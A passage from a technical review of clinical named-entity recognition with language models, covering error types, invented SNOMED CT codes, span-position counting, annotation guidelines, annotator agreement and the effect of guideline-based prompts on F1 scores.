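| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,139 | 20,281 | 4,280 | 4,096 | 813 | 4,488 |
| Phi-4 | 9,482 | 20,254 | 3,321 | 2,324 | 2,449 | 2,821 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12,797 | 16,935 | 4,422 | 3,934 | 1,110 | 5,536 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 20,609 | 8,178 | 6,416 | 4,047 | 1,260 | 8,596 |
| GPT-4o | 19,885 | 5,651 | 5,657 | 4,137 | 2,539 | 9,855 |

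In their examples, labelling famotidine, a stomach medicine, as a disease is a wrong type. Marking "interstitial fibrosis" where the answer key has only "fibrosis" is a wrong boundary. Marking "tacrolimus and prednisolone" as a single chemical merges two entities. Marking "P2X3" as a chemical in "P2X3 receptor" is spurious, because the key has no entity there.

The models differed more in the kinds of errors they made than in the number. Llama made about 34,000 errors and GPT-4o about 28,000. But Llama missed about half of all the entities, while GPT-4o missed 14% and marked far more text that the annotators had not marked. These spurious entities made up nearly a quarter of everything GPT-4o marked. If a hospital plans to have people check the output, GPT-4o's errors are easier to handle, because a reviewer can see and delete a spurious entity but has to read the whole note to find a missing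 one.

Ye and Mitchell tried to make the three more cautious models (Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma) mark more text, with little effect. Some answers were unusable, for example because the model listed its annotations at the end instead of marking them in the text. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Gemma gave unusable answers for 48% of the abstracts and GPT-4o for 0.3%. Ye and Mitchell excluded these answers when calculating F1, so the weaker models' scores somewhat overstate their performance.

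They also tested the effect of errors in the worked examples by replacing the human annotations with ones made by models and varying the share of errors. As the error rate in examples annotated by Gemma rose from 10% to 60%, Mistral's recall fell from 0.50 to 0.40 and its precision rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemma's main fault is leaving entities out, and its examples seem to have led Mistral to do the same. Mistral's F1 barely changed, whereas the F1 of the encoder BioLinkBERT fell from 0.63 to 0.41 after training on data with 60% errors from Phi-4. The tests with faulty prompts used only 40 abstracts and a single run, so small differences in their results mean little.

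All of these results come from research abstracts, not clinical notes. Like the Japanese case reports, abstracts are more polished than routine notes. None of the five categories covers symptoms the patient denies or a relative's illness. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Struggle in Token-Level Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a different mix of errors. Lu and colleagues used articles about rare diseases and asked models to write a B, I or O label after every word. GPT-4's average F1 across five entity types was 0.28 with instructions alone and 0.32 with five examples. When they sorted the errors in 50 sentences by hand, they found that GPT-4, with examples in its prompt, mostly got boundaries wrong, while a fine-tuned medical version of Llama 2 mostly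 missed entities. The format may have contributed to GPT-4's boundary errors, because the model had to label every word of an entity correctly in an unfamiliar notation.

In Ye and Mitchell's results, wrong boundaries make up only 11% to 23% of each model's errors, compared with 65.2% for the Chinese dataset mentioned earlier. The mix of errors evidently depends on the dataset, output format and training as well as the model, so a hospital would have to examine the errors a model makes on the hospital's own notes to know what its reviewers should look for.

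Models tend to make more errors when a text contains more items to extract. In the dictations examined in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the number of errors correlated more strongly with the number of items in the answer key (0.45) than with the length of the transcript (0.24). A long list can also reach the output limit, as in the Japanese study, and the model then misses the remaining items.

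The same work on dictations shows that a model can find the right information but put it in the wrong field. The model filled the schema's "Secondary diagnosis" field 61 times, while the annotators used it only 3 times. Models, especially weak ones, can also return entity types that are not in the schema. In the zero-shot test by Han and colleagues, the smallest model returned 1,486 entities with categories that were not on the list.

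### Finding the position of an entity

A database that links each entity back to the note needs the entity's position, for example characters 1,078 to 1,084. An encoder model provides this automatically, because the software records the position of each token it labels.

A generative model has to write the character positions itself, but it has no direct way to count characters because it receives the text as tokens of different lengths. To give the position of a word in the middle of a note, it would have to know and add up the lengths of all earlier tokens. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) calls the resulting positions "informed guesses".

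They compared several ways of asking for the same information. The texts were general ones, with people, places and organisations as the entities, and the scores measure how many characters of the predicted and correct spans overlap. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the model returns | F1 |
|---|---|
| Character positions | 0.277 |
| Character positions, with position numbers inserted in the input | 0.700 |
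| The words of each entity, which a program then looks up in the text | 0.817 |
| A copy of the whole text with tags around the entities | 0.828 |

The model was the same each time, so most of the errors in the first row come from counting characters. Reasoning helps with counting. When Semin and colleagues let the small model Qwen3-8B reason before answering, its score with character positions rose from 0.191 to 0.698, but it sometimes listed the characters one by one and ran out of output before giving an answer.

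In *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models*, Šuvalov, Lepson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also gave wrong positions for entities in medical text, in this case artificial Estonian health records. They instead asked the models for each entity's words and type, and had a program search the record for the words.

This search is now a common solution. The model returns a string such as "chest pain", and the program looks for that string in the note and records its location as the entity's position. The search fails if the exact string is not in the note, which can happen because models tend to correct misspellings or change capital letters when they copy text. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, the text had "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen, the model returned "Saint-Gaudens", and the search found nothing. Clinical notes contain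 many misspellings and odd spacings, so the problem is likely to be at least as common there.

A program can accept near matches, but it may then accept the wrong words. Semin and colleagues developed a stricter method that lets the model write only strings that occur in the text. This prevents invented wording, but it did not raise the Llama model's score for entities. It also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services often do not provide.

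Repeated mentions cause a different problem because a plain list of entities does not distinguish them. Suppose a note says "Admitted with chest pain" and later "No chest pain today", and the model returns "chest pain" once. If the program always takes the first mention, it may apply the label "absent" from today's entry to the symptom that brought the patient to hospital.

One remedy is to ask the model for an occurrence number as well, such as 2 for the second "chest pain" in the note. Semin and colleagues tested this on artificial word lists full of repeated phrases, where it raised Llama's F1 from 0.485 to 0.865. The model still has to count, but only a few repetitions rather than thousands of characters. Having the model tag a copy of the whole note also avoids the ambiguity, but the output is then longer than the note. The intensive-care notes described earlier are about 2,100 tokens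 long, so each would need more output than that, most of it copied text.

### Codes that do not exist

After a system finds an entity, it may have to link that entity to a code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) studied this step using 272 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, 68 of them for testing. The codes came from SNOMED CT, a large international vocabulary of medical concepts. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

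| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find entities, give character positions and codes | 12.2% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Find entities, give occurrence numbers and codes | 13.6% | 10.9% | 17.8% |
| Give codes for entities already marked | 14.3% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Choose each code from five that a search retrieved | 0% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

When each distinct code was counted only once, the share of hallucinations in the first three tasks was much higher, at 19% to 55%. Real codes for common concepts recur many times, whereas most invented codes appear only once or a few times.

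Most of the codes that the models invented look like SNOMED CT codes, but software can detect that they are invalid. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which a formula calculates from the other digits. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit.

Three other kinds of error are harder to notice:

- **Retired codes.** About 3% to 5% of distinct codes were real but no longer active, except when the model chose from retrieved codes.
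- **Codes from other vocabularies.** GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. For "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, it gave the correct LOINC code in one place and the code for the largest dimension of a tumour in another.
- **Codes from local extensions.** Some codes belonged to additions that particular organisations have made to SNOMED CT, including Britain's National Health Service and the US health company Kaiser Permanente. These codes are valid, but mixing them makes records hard to compare.

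The models most often invented codes for short laboratory abbreviations such as MCV, MCH and RDW. They invented codes just as readily when Born and colleagues gave them the correct spans, so poor entity extraction was not the main cause.

A real code can still be the wrong one for an entity. Given the correct spans, Claude Opus 4.6 returned the expected code for 45% of entities, a nonexistent code for 14%, and a real code that differed from the answer key for the other 41% or so. Some of these differences are slight, such as a code for measuring creatinine instead of one for measuring it in serum. The accuracy figures are less dependable than the hallucination rates because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing tool, and used that tool to revise the answer key. Anyone can check whether a code exists without an answer key.

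Retrieval removed nearly all the invented codes, but its effect on accuracy is unclear. Claude Opus's F1 fell from 0.61 on the task that used occurrence numbers to 0.23 with retrieval, while a score for the overlap between predicted and correct spans with the same code rose from 0.09 to 0.15. The tests also confirm the trouble with counting, since Claude Opus's F1 was 0.03 when it had to give character positions, compared with 0.61 when it gave occurrence numbers.

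Newer models have replaced all three and may invent fewer codes. A hospital should still check every code against the current edition of the vocabulary, which takes almost no effort.

### The wrong person or the wrong status

A model can copy a phrase exactly but misstate what the note means. In Han and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned Med42-70B identified 92% of findings about the patient but only 41% of those about other people. The gap was larger for numerical values, at 94% and 22%.

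Some of these categories follow conventions that have little to do with people. In one sentence, the answer key assigned the "3" in a blood-sugar conversion formula to "others", and the model assigned it to the patient. The categories for other people are also rare, with 155 findings in the test set compared with 2,318 for the patient, so the model had few examples to learn from. Still, a model that misses or misassigns most findings about relatives is poorly suited to studying family history.

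Negation was much less of a problem in the same test. Med42-70B reached an F1 of 0.95 on negative expressions about the patient and 0.92 on those about others. These scores do not measure whether a system connects each negative expression to the right finding, which it also has to do.

Models can easily confuse related categories when context is missing. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* examined the remaining errors of its two best models on dental notes. The models confused a patient's own conditions with the family's, and drugs the patient is allergic to with drugs the patient takes. They also sometimes mistook a clinician's advice for something the patient already does. The project had split the notes into sentences, so a model might see a drug name without the heading "Allergies" above it. Giving the model more of the note should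 prevent some of these errors.

Later steps can also reverse the meaning of a correct extraction. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a system that suggests diagnoses from a description of the patient. One component matches each finding to the most similar term in a standard list of symptoms and signs. In 26 cases, it turned a denied finding into a present one. "Denied: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis", and "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance, a genetic disease. The system then counted these as evidence for a diagnosis. Checking only the original extraction would have missed these errors, because it had kept the denials.

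### Errors that mislead and errors that do not

A false record of coughing up blood could mislead a doctor or put the wrong patients into a study. Many other errors would not mislead anyone. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the answer key labels a Japanese phrase for the superficial dermis, a layer of the skin, as a single tissue entity. Med42-70B split it into "dermis", a tissue, and "superficial layer", a spatial concept. Exact matching counts this as two wrong entities and one missed entity, but a reader would still learn which layer the note describes.

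People disagree about boundaries too. When two medical experts marked procedures in Estonian records for Šuvalov and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.48, and many of the disagreements were about whether to include words such as the procedure's location in the body. But some boundary errors change the meaning. If a model shortens "family history of breast cancer" to "breast cancer", the output attributes the disease to the patient instead of a relative.

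Clinicians have judged which errors matter in only a few studies. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a cancer specialist reviewed 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked as wrong, out of 1,664. The specialist judged that 48 contained clinically significant errors, 15 contained insignificant ones, and 15 were correct. The models were answering questions about patients, not marking entities, so the proportions may differ for extraction. The specialist did not review the answers that the grader had accepted.

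In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) used two of Google's Gemini models and hand-written rules to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors then compared samples of the extracted information directly with the notes, making 13,744 separate judgements. They rated 99.8% of allergies, 97.2% of discharge medications and 92.2% of important test results correct. These figures are much higher than most of the F1 scores above, partly because the doctors judged whether the information was right, not whether the span matched an answer key. Seeing the model's answer as they judged it may also have made them more lenient.

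A missed entity matters less when the output contains the same information elsewhere. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) found that the model tended to return only one event of each type per record when extracting social factors that affect health. This does no harm if the record has only one, but if a patient used to smoke and now chews tobacco, the output could omit one of the two. A list of patients with diabetes is still correct if the model misses one of five mentions in a note, but a penicillin allergy may be mentioned only once, and missing that mention would leave the allergy out entirely.

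## How do the entity schema and the annotation guidelines decide what counts as correct?

Some outputs are wrong under any guidelines, such as a drug that isn't in the note. Others, such as an entity with a missing adjective, are wrong only because one project's guidelines require the adjective. A score therefore measures agreement with a particular set of guidelines, and the same output can score well under one set and badly under another.

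### One output, two answer keys

In the earlier knee-pain example, the model returned four entities from the note "Patient with severe left knee pain denies fever; takes metformin 500 mg for type 2 diabetes". Its exact-match F1 was 0.50 under the first guidelines.

Suppose a second hospital has different guidelines. Its annotators mark only the core term for a problem, include the dose in a drug's span, and leave out anything the patient denies, so their answer key has three entities.

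| Model's output | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| knee pain | severe left knee pain | knee pain |
| fever | fever | – |
| metformin 500 mg | metformin | metformin 500 mg |
| type 2 diabetes | type 2 diabetes | type 2 diabetes |
| **Exact F1** | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| **Relaxed F1** | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Scored against the second key, the same model on the same note has three true positives, one false positive ("fever") and no false negatives. Precision is 0.75 (3/4), recall is 1.00 (3/3), and F1 is 0.86.

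Relaxed matching doesn't solve the problem. It accepts differences in boundaries, but no entity in the second key overlaps with "fever", so the relaxed score falls from 1.00 to 0.86 while the exact score rises.

An annotator who marked the sentence exactly as the first hospital's guidelines require would score lower than the model against the second hospital's key. Only "type 2 diabetes" would match exactly, for an F1 of 0.29, even though the annotator had made no medical error.

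### What the guidelines have to settle

Annotators who are told to mark only core terms need help deciding which words to include. "Severe" and "left" are easy to drop, but "type 2" is part of the disease's name. Under NaCTeM's *Curation of COPD Phenotypes*, a set of guidelines for text about a chronic lung disease, annotators leave out modifiers that are not part of the name, such as "treated" in "treated pulmonary TB", but keep the word "disease" in "GOLD stage IV disease".

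The 2010 i2b2 guidelines are closer to the first key. Hu, Chen and colleagues put some of the rules into their prompts, including "Only complete noun phrases (NPs) and adjective phrases (APs) should be marked." Another rule excludes terms "only used as modifiers in a noun phrase", so an annotator would presumably not mark the "diabetes" in "diabetes clinic". A complete noun phrase can include its article. In example sentences from *Precursor-induced conditional random fields*, which use the same three types, the marked tests include "the BUN" (a blood test of kidney function) and "a GI work-up". A model that returned "BUN" would fail an exact match because it left out "the".

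The right approach to modifiers depends on the purpose. In *Is Boundary Annotation Necessary?*, Andrade, Yada and Aramaki (2024) point out that acute and chronic inflammation of the gallbladder have different diagnosis codes, so dropping the adjective loses the information needed to tell them apart. They also describe a model that returned "severe liver atrophy" where the answer key had only "liver atrophy". The longer answer was wrong under that key, though a doctor might well prefer it.

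Annotation guidelines need rules for which numbers and units belong in a span. Under *FACTS VSO AnnotationGuidelines*, annotators mark the shortest span that still refers to the same thing, which is just "girl" in "a 16 year old girl". But they include the unit with a measurement, because a length of 5 is meaningless without one. Hu, Zuo and colleagues treat a drug's strength as a separate entity, so in "Ortho Micronor 0.35 MG", a contraceptive, the drug span is only "Ortho Micronor".

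How guidelines treat a grammatical particle can change the number of entities. The *MedNLP-2 Annotation Guidelines*, written for Japanese text, tell annotators not to mark the linking particle "no", so a phrase meaning roughly "noon on the 27th, the previous day" contains two time entities. A model that returned the whole phrase as one entity would fail an exact match even though it had identified the date correctly.

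Concepts that share words are harder to annotate. In *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*, Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025) discuss the phrase "Family History of cancer—lung and liver", which mentions two cancers but uses the word "cancer" only once. Their guidelines did not allow spans to overlap, so annotators had to put the code for liver cancer on "liver" alone. It was unclear whether the code for lung cancer should go on "cancer—lung" or just "lung", and annotators were inconsistent. Davidson and colleagues now think it would be better to attach both codes to the whole phrase.

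Projects also treat absent findings differently. The Sentinel guidelines require annotators to mark them. Andrade and colleagues told their annotators to leave them out, along with a rash that had disappeared. But they did have annotators mark a suspected disease, even if the possibility was slight. Hu, Zuo and colleagues mark the problem and also mark the negating word as a separate entity linked to it.

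Davidson and colleagues' annotators coded the 272 discharge summaries that Born and colleagues later used to study invented codes. The annotators had no separate label for absence, and they normally gave a denied finding the same code as a present one. However, SNOMED CT has separate codes for the presence and absence of a few findings, such as "swollen abdomen" and "normal abdominal contour". Annotators could reasonably use either code for a patient whose abdomen was not swollen, and Davidson and colleagues report that this caused confusion.

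The same collection doesn't record who has a condition. A mother's breast cancer gets the ordinary code for breast cancer, so a model gets full credit for returning that code, and its score doesn't measure whether it can tell the patient from a relative. Hu, Zuo and colleagues do mark who has the condition. The guidelines also have to cover diseases that a note mentions but nobody in it has. Andrade and colleagues excluded general statements, such as a remark that raised liver enzymes can indicate a particular bile-duct disease.

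Finally, some entities fit more than one type. In one of the worked examples that Hu, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4, a patient "had undergone arthroscopy years prior to admission", and the arthroscopy is labeled a test. Surgeons use arthroscopy both to look inside a joint and to repair it, and the sentence does not specify which. A model that answered "treatment" would be wrong according to the answer key, even though it might be right about the patient. Similarly, the guidelines of Hu, Zuo and colleagues define treatments to include substances given for a problem, which covers every drug, even though drugs have their own type.

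Some questions about what counts as correct come up only after a model gets them "wrong". The GPT models often labelled consultations as tests, so Hu, Chen and colleagues added a rule to the prompt: "Consultation procedures should not be annotated as tests." Without that rule, a new annotator could easily have made the same choice.

### The cost of finer entity types

With only three types, a researcher can find all the treatments in a set of notes but cannot separate drugs from operations. Finer types make the results more useful, but they give annotators more decisions to disagree about and leave fewer examples of each type.

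Ogren, Savova and Chute (2008), in *Constructing Evaluation Corpora for Automated Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, measured how agreement falls as annotators record more about each entity. Four annotators marked disorders in 160 clinical notes, and gave each one a SNOMED CT code and labels for its context and status. On the 100 notes used to measure agreement, the results were:

| What the annotators had to agree on | Agreement |
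|---|---|
| Span | 90.9% |
| Status | 86.0% |
| Context | 84.8% |
| Code | 81.7% |
| All four together | 74.6% |

The annotators nearly always found the same text, but about a quarter of the annotations differed in at least one respect. A project that reports only the 90.9% would make its database seem more consistent than it is.

These differences persist even when annotators share guidelines. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) had two medically trained annotators code 20 short texts under one guideline. Their disagreements fell into five categories.

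Across projects, agreement does not consistently fall as the schema grows. Davidson and colleagues report an agreement of 0.85 with more than 200,000 codes to choose from, while Hu, Zuo and colleagues report 75.4% to 82.5% with four main types and their modifiers. But Davidson and colleagues ignored boundary differences, and Hu, Zuo and colleagues measured agreement while they were still training their annotators. Ogren and colleagues' figures are better evidence because they come from the same people and the same notes.

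Scores for rare entity types are unstable. *Multi-head CRF classifier for biomedical multi-class named entity recognition* describes several Spanish collections, one of which sorts drug and protein mentions into four types. The largest type has 4,398 of the 7,624 mentions, while the smallest has 50, of which 13 are in the test set. Missing one of those 13 lowers recall for that type by almost eight percentage points.

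Some categories appear rarely or not at all in a new set of notes. Hu, Zuo and colleagues marked 2,575 links between a problem and the person who has it in their training notes from UT Physicians, but there are none in their i2b2 test notes. The i2b2 notes also contain just one example of a problem that arises only under a certain condition, so a score for either category on i2b2 would be meaningless.

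SNOMED CT is an extreme case because each code acts as its own category. In *SNO-PI*, Songsiritat (2026) counts 6,595 different codes in the 272 annotated summaries, about 3% of the 219,000 that annotators could have used. Of those 6,595 codes, 2,504 appear only once. About a fifth of the codes in a typical sample of 20 test notes do not appear in the 174 summaries used for training.

The models in Davidson and colleagues' competition did badly on such codes. The score for each code is the number of characters that both the model and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked "CT head" and the model marked only "CT", the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The final score is the average over all codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. The winning program scored 0.53 on codes it had seen in training and 0.27 on the others.

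This method gives no credit for a near miss. Songsiritat gives the example of a model that returns the code for a kidney stone when the answer key has a staghorn stone, a large, branching kidney stone. That model scores zero, as does one that returns an unrelated disease. If the schema had only three types, both models would be correct to label the stone a problem.

### A trial without exact boundaries

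Annotators often disagree about boundaries, so one option is to stop asking for exact ones. Andrade and colleagues tested this on 100 Japanese case reports. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked diseases and symptoms in three ways. With the traditional method, they selected the exact span. With the "lenient span" method, they selected roughly the right text and did not correct small errors. With the "point" method, they clicked once anywhere on the entity. Two annotators marked each report with each method.

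Andrade and colleagues then trained an encoder model on each set of annotations and tested it on 75 other reports from the same collection, which already had an answer key. A point has no length, so they trained a second model to expand each point into a likely span.

| Method | Average time per annotator | Agreement (kappa) | Model's exact F1 | Model's relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span | 1 h 45 min | 0.731 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
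| Lenient span | 1 h 24 min | 0.774 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Point | 1 h 17 min | 0.811 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Point, expanded to a span | 1 h 17 min | 0.811 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

Annotators who marked lenient spans saved 20% to 26% of their time and agreed more often, but the models trained on their annotations did worse. The drop in relaxed F1 is surprising, because relaxed matching should accept imprecise boundaries. It happened partly because the model trained on lenient spans tended to merge several neighbouring entities into one.

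The gain in agreement is less impressive than it looks because the test for points was easier. Andrade and colleagues counted two clicks as agreeing if they were within three characters of each other. When they required the same character, kappa was only 0.326.

The time savings also varied a lot between annotators. One took over three hours with exact spans and saved more than an hour with lenient ones, while another took 30% longer with lenient spans. The exact-span session came last, six months after the others, so practice may have made it faster and the true savings may be larger.

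The trial also shows how much a change of guidelines can lower a model's scores. A model trained on the collection's original annotations reached an exact F1 of 0.75 and a relaxed F1 of 0.89, while the one trained on the new exact spans reached 0.64 and 0.79. Both models learned from precise boundaries, but the new annotators had captured only about 84% of the original entities. Andrade and colleagues suspect that their guidelines differed from the original ones. They also merged each pair of annotations automatically, keeping the longer span whenever two people disagreed, and nobody reviewed the result. They do not separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the merging.

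A hospital counting patients with a symptom might accept the lower score to get faster annotation. The time saved would not justify the lower score if the annotations were meant to train a model that another project will score on exact spans.

### Identical text with different labels

Even finished reference annotations can be inconsistent with their own guidelines. Six clinicians annotated the 272 discharge summaries for Davidson and colleagues. Teams usually train annotators until they agree and only then begin the main work. Here, every new note raised cases that the guidelines didn't cover, so the team annotated in weekly batches and discussed problems as they went. As a result, a decision made in the last week could contradict annotations from the first week.

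Songsiritat, who built the program that led the public ranking for this dataset in October 2026, found clear signs that annotators had individual habits. They marked the abbreviation "pcp" every time it appeared in 32 notes and left it unmarked throughout 38 others. "PCP" can mean a primary care provider or a rare type of pneumonia, which might explain a few of the differences but hardly all of them.

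The pattern extends beyond a single abbreviation. If you know only the phrase, you can correctly predict in 70.9% of cases whether the annotators marked it. If you also know whether they marked the same phrase elsewhere in the note, the figure rises to 83.5%. Annotators seem to have been fairly consistent within a note but less so between notes. Born and colleagues also noticed the problem, citing "BLOOD Glucose", which annotators labeled in some places but not in others.

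Annotators also chose different codes for the same words. Davidson and colleagues looked at five phrases, including "stable" and "no substantial change", which annotators coded 238 times in total. They used the code for "patient's condition stable" 206 times and the code for "symptom not changed" 20 times. All three prize-winning programs scored zero on "symptom not changed". A program that always picks the more common code will be right most of the time, and a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two codes.

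The organisers have since corrected some of the errors. *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quality review affected about 4.5% of the annotations, adjusting spans, changing codes, removing some annotations and adding missing ones. Scores from before and after the review are therefore not strictly comparable, although the notes are the same.

Born and colleagues used their company's own system to revise the answer key. On the revised key, that system scored 0.78, while the winning program from the original competition, retrained on the revised annotations, scored 0.50. They acknowledge that this comparison is not fair, and present their own score as an estimate of what a system can achieve when its choices about detail and boundaries match those in the key. It is impossible to tell how much of the 0.28 difference comes from that match and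 how much from a better system.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

A model can sometimes score higher than the agreement between annotators. Researchers often treat that agreement as the highest score a model can reach, which seems plausible because the annotators wrote the answers. Davidson and colleagues, for example, call their agreement of 0.85 an "upper bound" on the score of any program.

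A simple calculation shows why. Suppose annotators have to decide whether to mark each of many phrases, and each annotator follows the guidelines 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two annotators agree when both follow the guidelines or both slip:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that always followed the guidelines would agree with either annotator 90% of the time, more often than the annotators agree with each other (82%). If the answer key came from a majority vote of three annotators, the model would agree with it about 97% of the time, because two annotators rarely mislabel the same phrase.

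Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult phrases, so voting helps less in practice, but it still helps. Ogren and colleagues found that building a consensus from two independent sets of annotations could reduce disagreement by 32.3%. Hardman and colleagues report that about 70% of the annotations in the SNOMED CT dataset had a second annotator, with a third person voting on any disagreement. The agreement between two individuals is a poor guide to how well a model could match an answer key made by consensus or voting.

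Hu, Zuo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-70B had a higher exact F1 on all four sources of notes than any of their annotators' agreement figures, so the model appears to exceed the ceiling set by annotator agreement. The comparison exaggerates the model's advantage, because the annotators were still in training and their figures also covered the links between entities. But it does show that agreement measured during training can be well below the score a model can achieve against the finished reference annotations.

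Differences in annotators' habits limit how accurate a model can be when the note gives no clue about who marked it. If half the annotators always mark "pcp" and half never do, a model can only guess whether it will be marked in a new note. More training data would not fix such errors, but a rule about "pcp" would. Songsiritat believes some of the remaining errors on the SNOMED CT dataset are of this kind.

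Errors in the answer key also limit the score, even if all the annotators agree. Hu, Zuo and colleagues' models, for example, lost points for finding entities that the annotators had missed. One remedy is to have an expert recheck the cases where the model and the key disagree. Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues did this in *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026) for three of the items that their models extracted from journal articles. This method cannot find errors that the model and the key share.

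Agreement and accuracy are also hard to compare when they are measured differently. The agreement score of 0.85 for the SNOMED CT dataset ignores boundaries and pools all of two annotators' annotations, so common codes count most. The programs' scores include boundaries and weight every code equally, and Songsiritat's program scored 0.54 on that measure. Two clinicians compared in the same way would probably also score below 0.85, because they would lose points for boundaries and rare codes, so the gap between the program and a human annotator is probably smaller than the difference between 0.85 and 0.54. To measure that gap, the organisers could ask a clinician who didn't help make the key to annotate the test notes, then score that person the same way as the programs.

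## Does putting the annotation guidelines in the prompt help?

A model can lose points because it does not know a project's annotation rules. Putting those rules in the prompt raises F1 in most published tests, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to 0.27. The gain tends to be largest for entity types with unusual definitions. In a few tests, a longer prompt did worse than a short one.

### What goes into the prompt

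For the first hospital in the knee-pain example, a short guideline-based prompt might contain these parts:

| Part | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Task and format | List every problem, drug and test in the note. Copy each one exactly and give its type. |
| Type definitions | A problem is anything about the patient's body or mind that may be abnormal. A test is anything done to look for or measure a problem. |
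| Boundary rules | Include a problem's severity and location. Leave the dose out of a drug. Mark problems that the patient denies. |
| Correction from past errors | An abnormal test result is a test, not a problem. |
| Example | In "Mild chronic cough, no wheeze. On salbutamol 100 mcg", the problems are "mild chronic cough" and "wheeze", and the drug is "salbutamol". |

The definitions and boundary rules come from the guidelines that human annotators use. The corrections come from running the model on annotated notes and looking for recurring mistakes.

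The full guidelines used in *Improving LLM-based event extraction with annotation guidelines* run to about 17,000 words, and the researchers condensed them by hand to fewer than 3,000. This made the commercial models cheaper to use and gave the researchers more control over which rules went into the prompt. However, a summary may leave out a rule needed to annotate a difficult phrase.

### Adding one part at a time

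Hu, Chen and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of such prompts on clinical text, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started with a prompt that described the task and output format, then added definitions and rules from the guidelines, then corrections, and finally one or five randomly chosen examples.

They used the discharge summaries from MTSamples and 91 reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a US database of health problems after vaccination. In the vaccine reports, the models had to distinguish adverse events of the nervous system from other adverse events, and investigations from procedures. Each cell gives the exact F1 and then the relaxed F1:

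| Prompt | GPT-3.5, MTSamples | GPT-4, MTSamples | GPT-3.5, vaccine reports | GPT-4, vaccine reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format | 0.393 / 0.634 | 0.514 / 0.804 | 0.227 / 0.288 | 0.408 / 0.583 |
| + definitions and rules | 0.428 / 0.707 | 0.523 / 0.827 | 0.297 / 0.359 | 0.495 / 0.660 |
| + corrections | 0.436 / 0.719 | 0.526 / 0.838 | 0.331 / 0.431 | 0.500 / 0.686 |
| + one example | 0.468 / 0.779 | 0.532 / 0.849 | 0.401 / 0.531 | 0.522 / 0.690 |
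| + five examples instead of one | 0.493 / 0.794 | 0.593 / 0.861 | 0.474 / 0.676 | 0.542 / 0.736 |
| Fine-tuned encoder (BioClinicalBERT) | 0.785 / 0.901 | 0.785 / 0.901 | 0.668 / 0.802 | 0.668 / 0.802 |

Every addition to the prompt raised F1, but the size of each gain depended on the dataset. On MTSamples, the definitions, rules and corrections together added 0.012 to GPT-4's exact F1, while the five examples added 0.067. On the vaccine reports, the definitions and rules added 0.087 and the five examples added 0.042.

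The entity types may explain the difference. GPT-4 needed little guidance to identify medical problems, but without the guidelines it had no way to separate nervous-system events from other adverse events as this project did. Adding the definitions and rules raised its relaxed precision on the vaccine reports from 0.599 to 0.743. On MTSamples, the same step mainly raised recall, from 0.852 to 0.919, and slightly lowered precision.

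These figures do not show how much each part contributes by itself. Hu, Chen and colleagues always added the parts in the same order, so the measured gain from the examples includes only what the rules had not already supplied. The test sets are also small. MTSamples has 284 test entities, so a change of 0.01 in F1 reflects only a few of them.

The full prompt brought GPT-4 within 0.04 of the fine-tuned encoder on MTSamples under relaxed matching, but left it 0.19 behind under exact matching. Although the prompt included the rule about complete noun phrases, the GPT models still made mistakes about whether to include "the" in "the study drug" or "another large" in "another large stroke". The encoder had learned such conventions from several hundred annotated entities, and one sentence of instruction was evidently not enough to teach them to GPT-4.

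### Tests with newer models

*Efficient medical NER with limited data* (2025) compares eight prompt patterns that combine examples with guidelines of varying detail. It tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on texts from the 2012 and 2014 i2b2 collections and from MedTxt-CR, a set of case reports. Adding detailed guidelines to a prompt that already had examples improved recall and F1 in most cases. The reported improvement does not extend to precision, which suggests that the guidelines mostly led the models to find more entities.

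Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, gave more capable models the original human guidelines with only light changes to the formatting. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek on 100 research abstracts from each of three collections. The exact F1 scores without and with the guidelines were:

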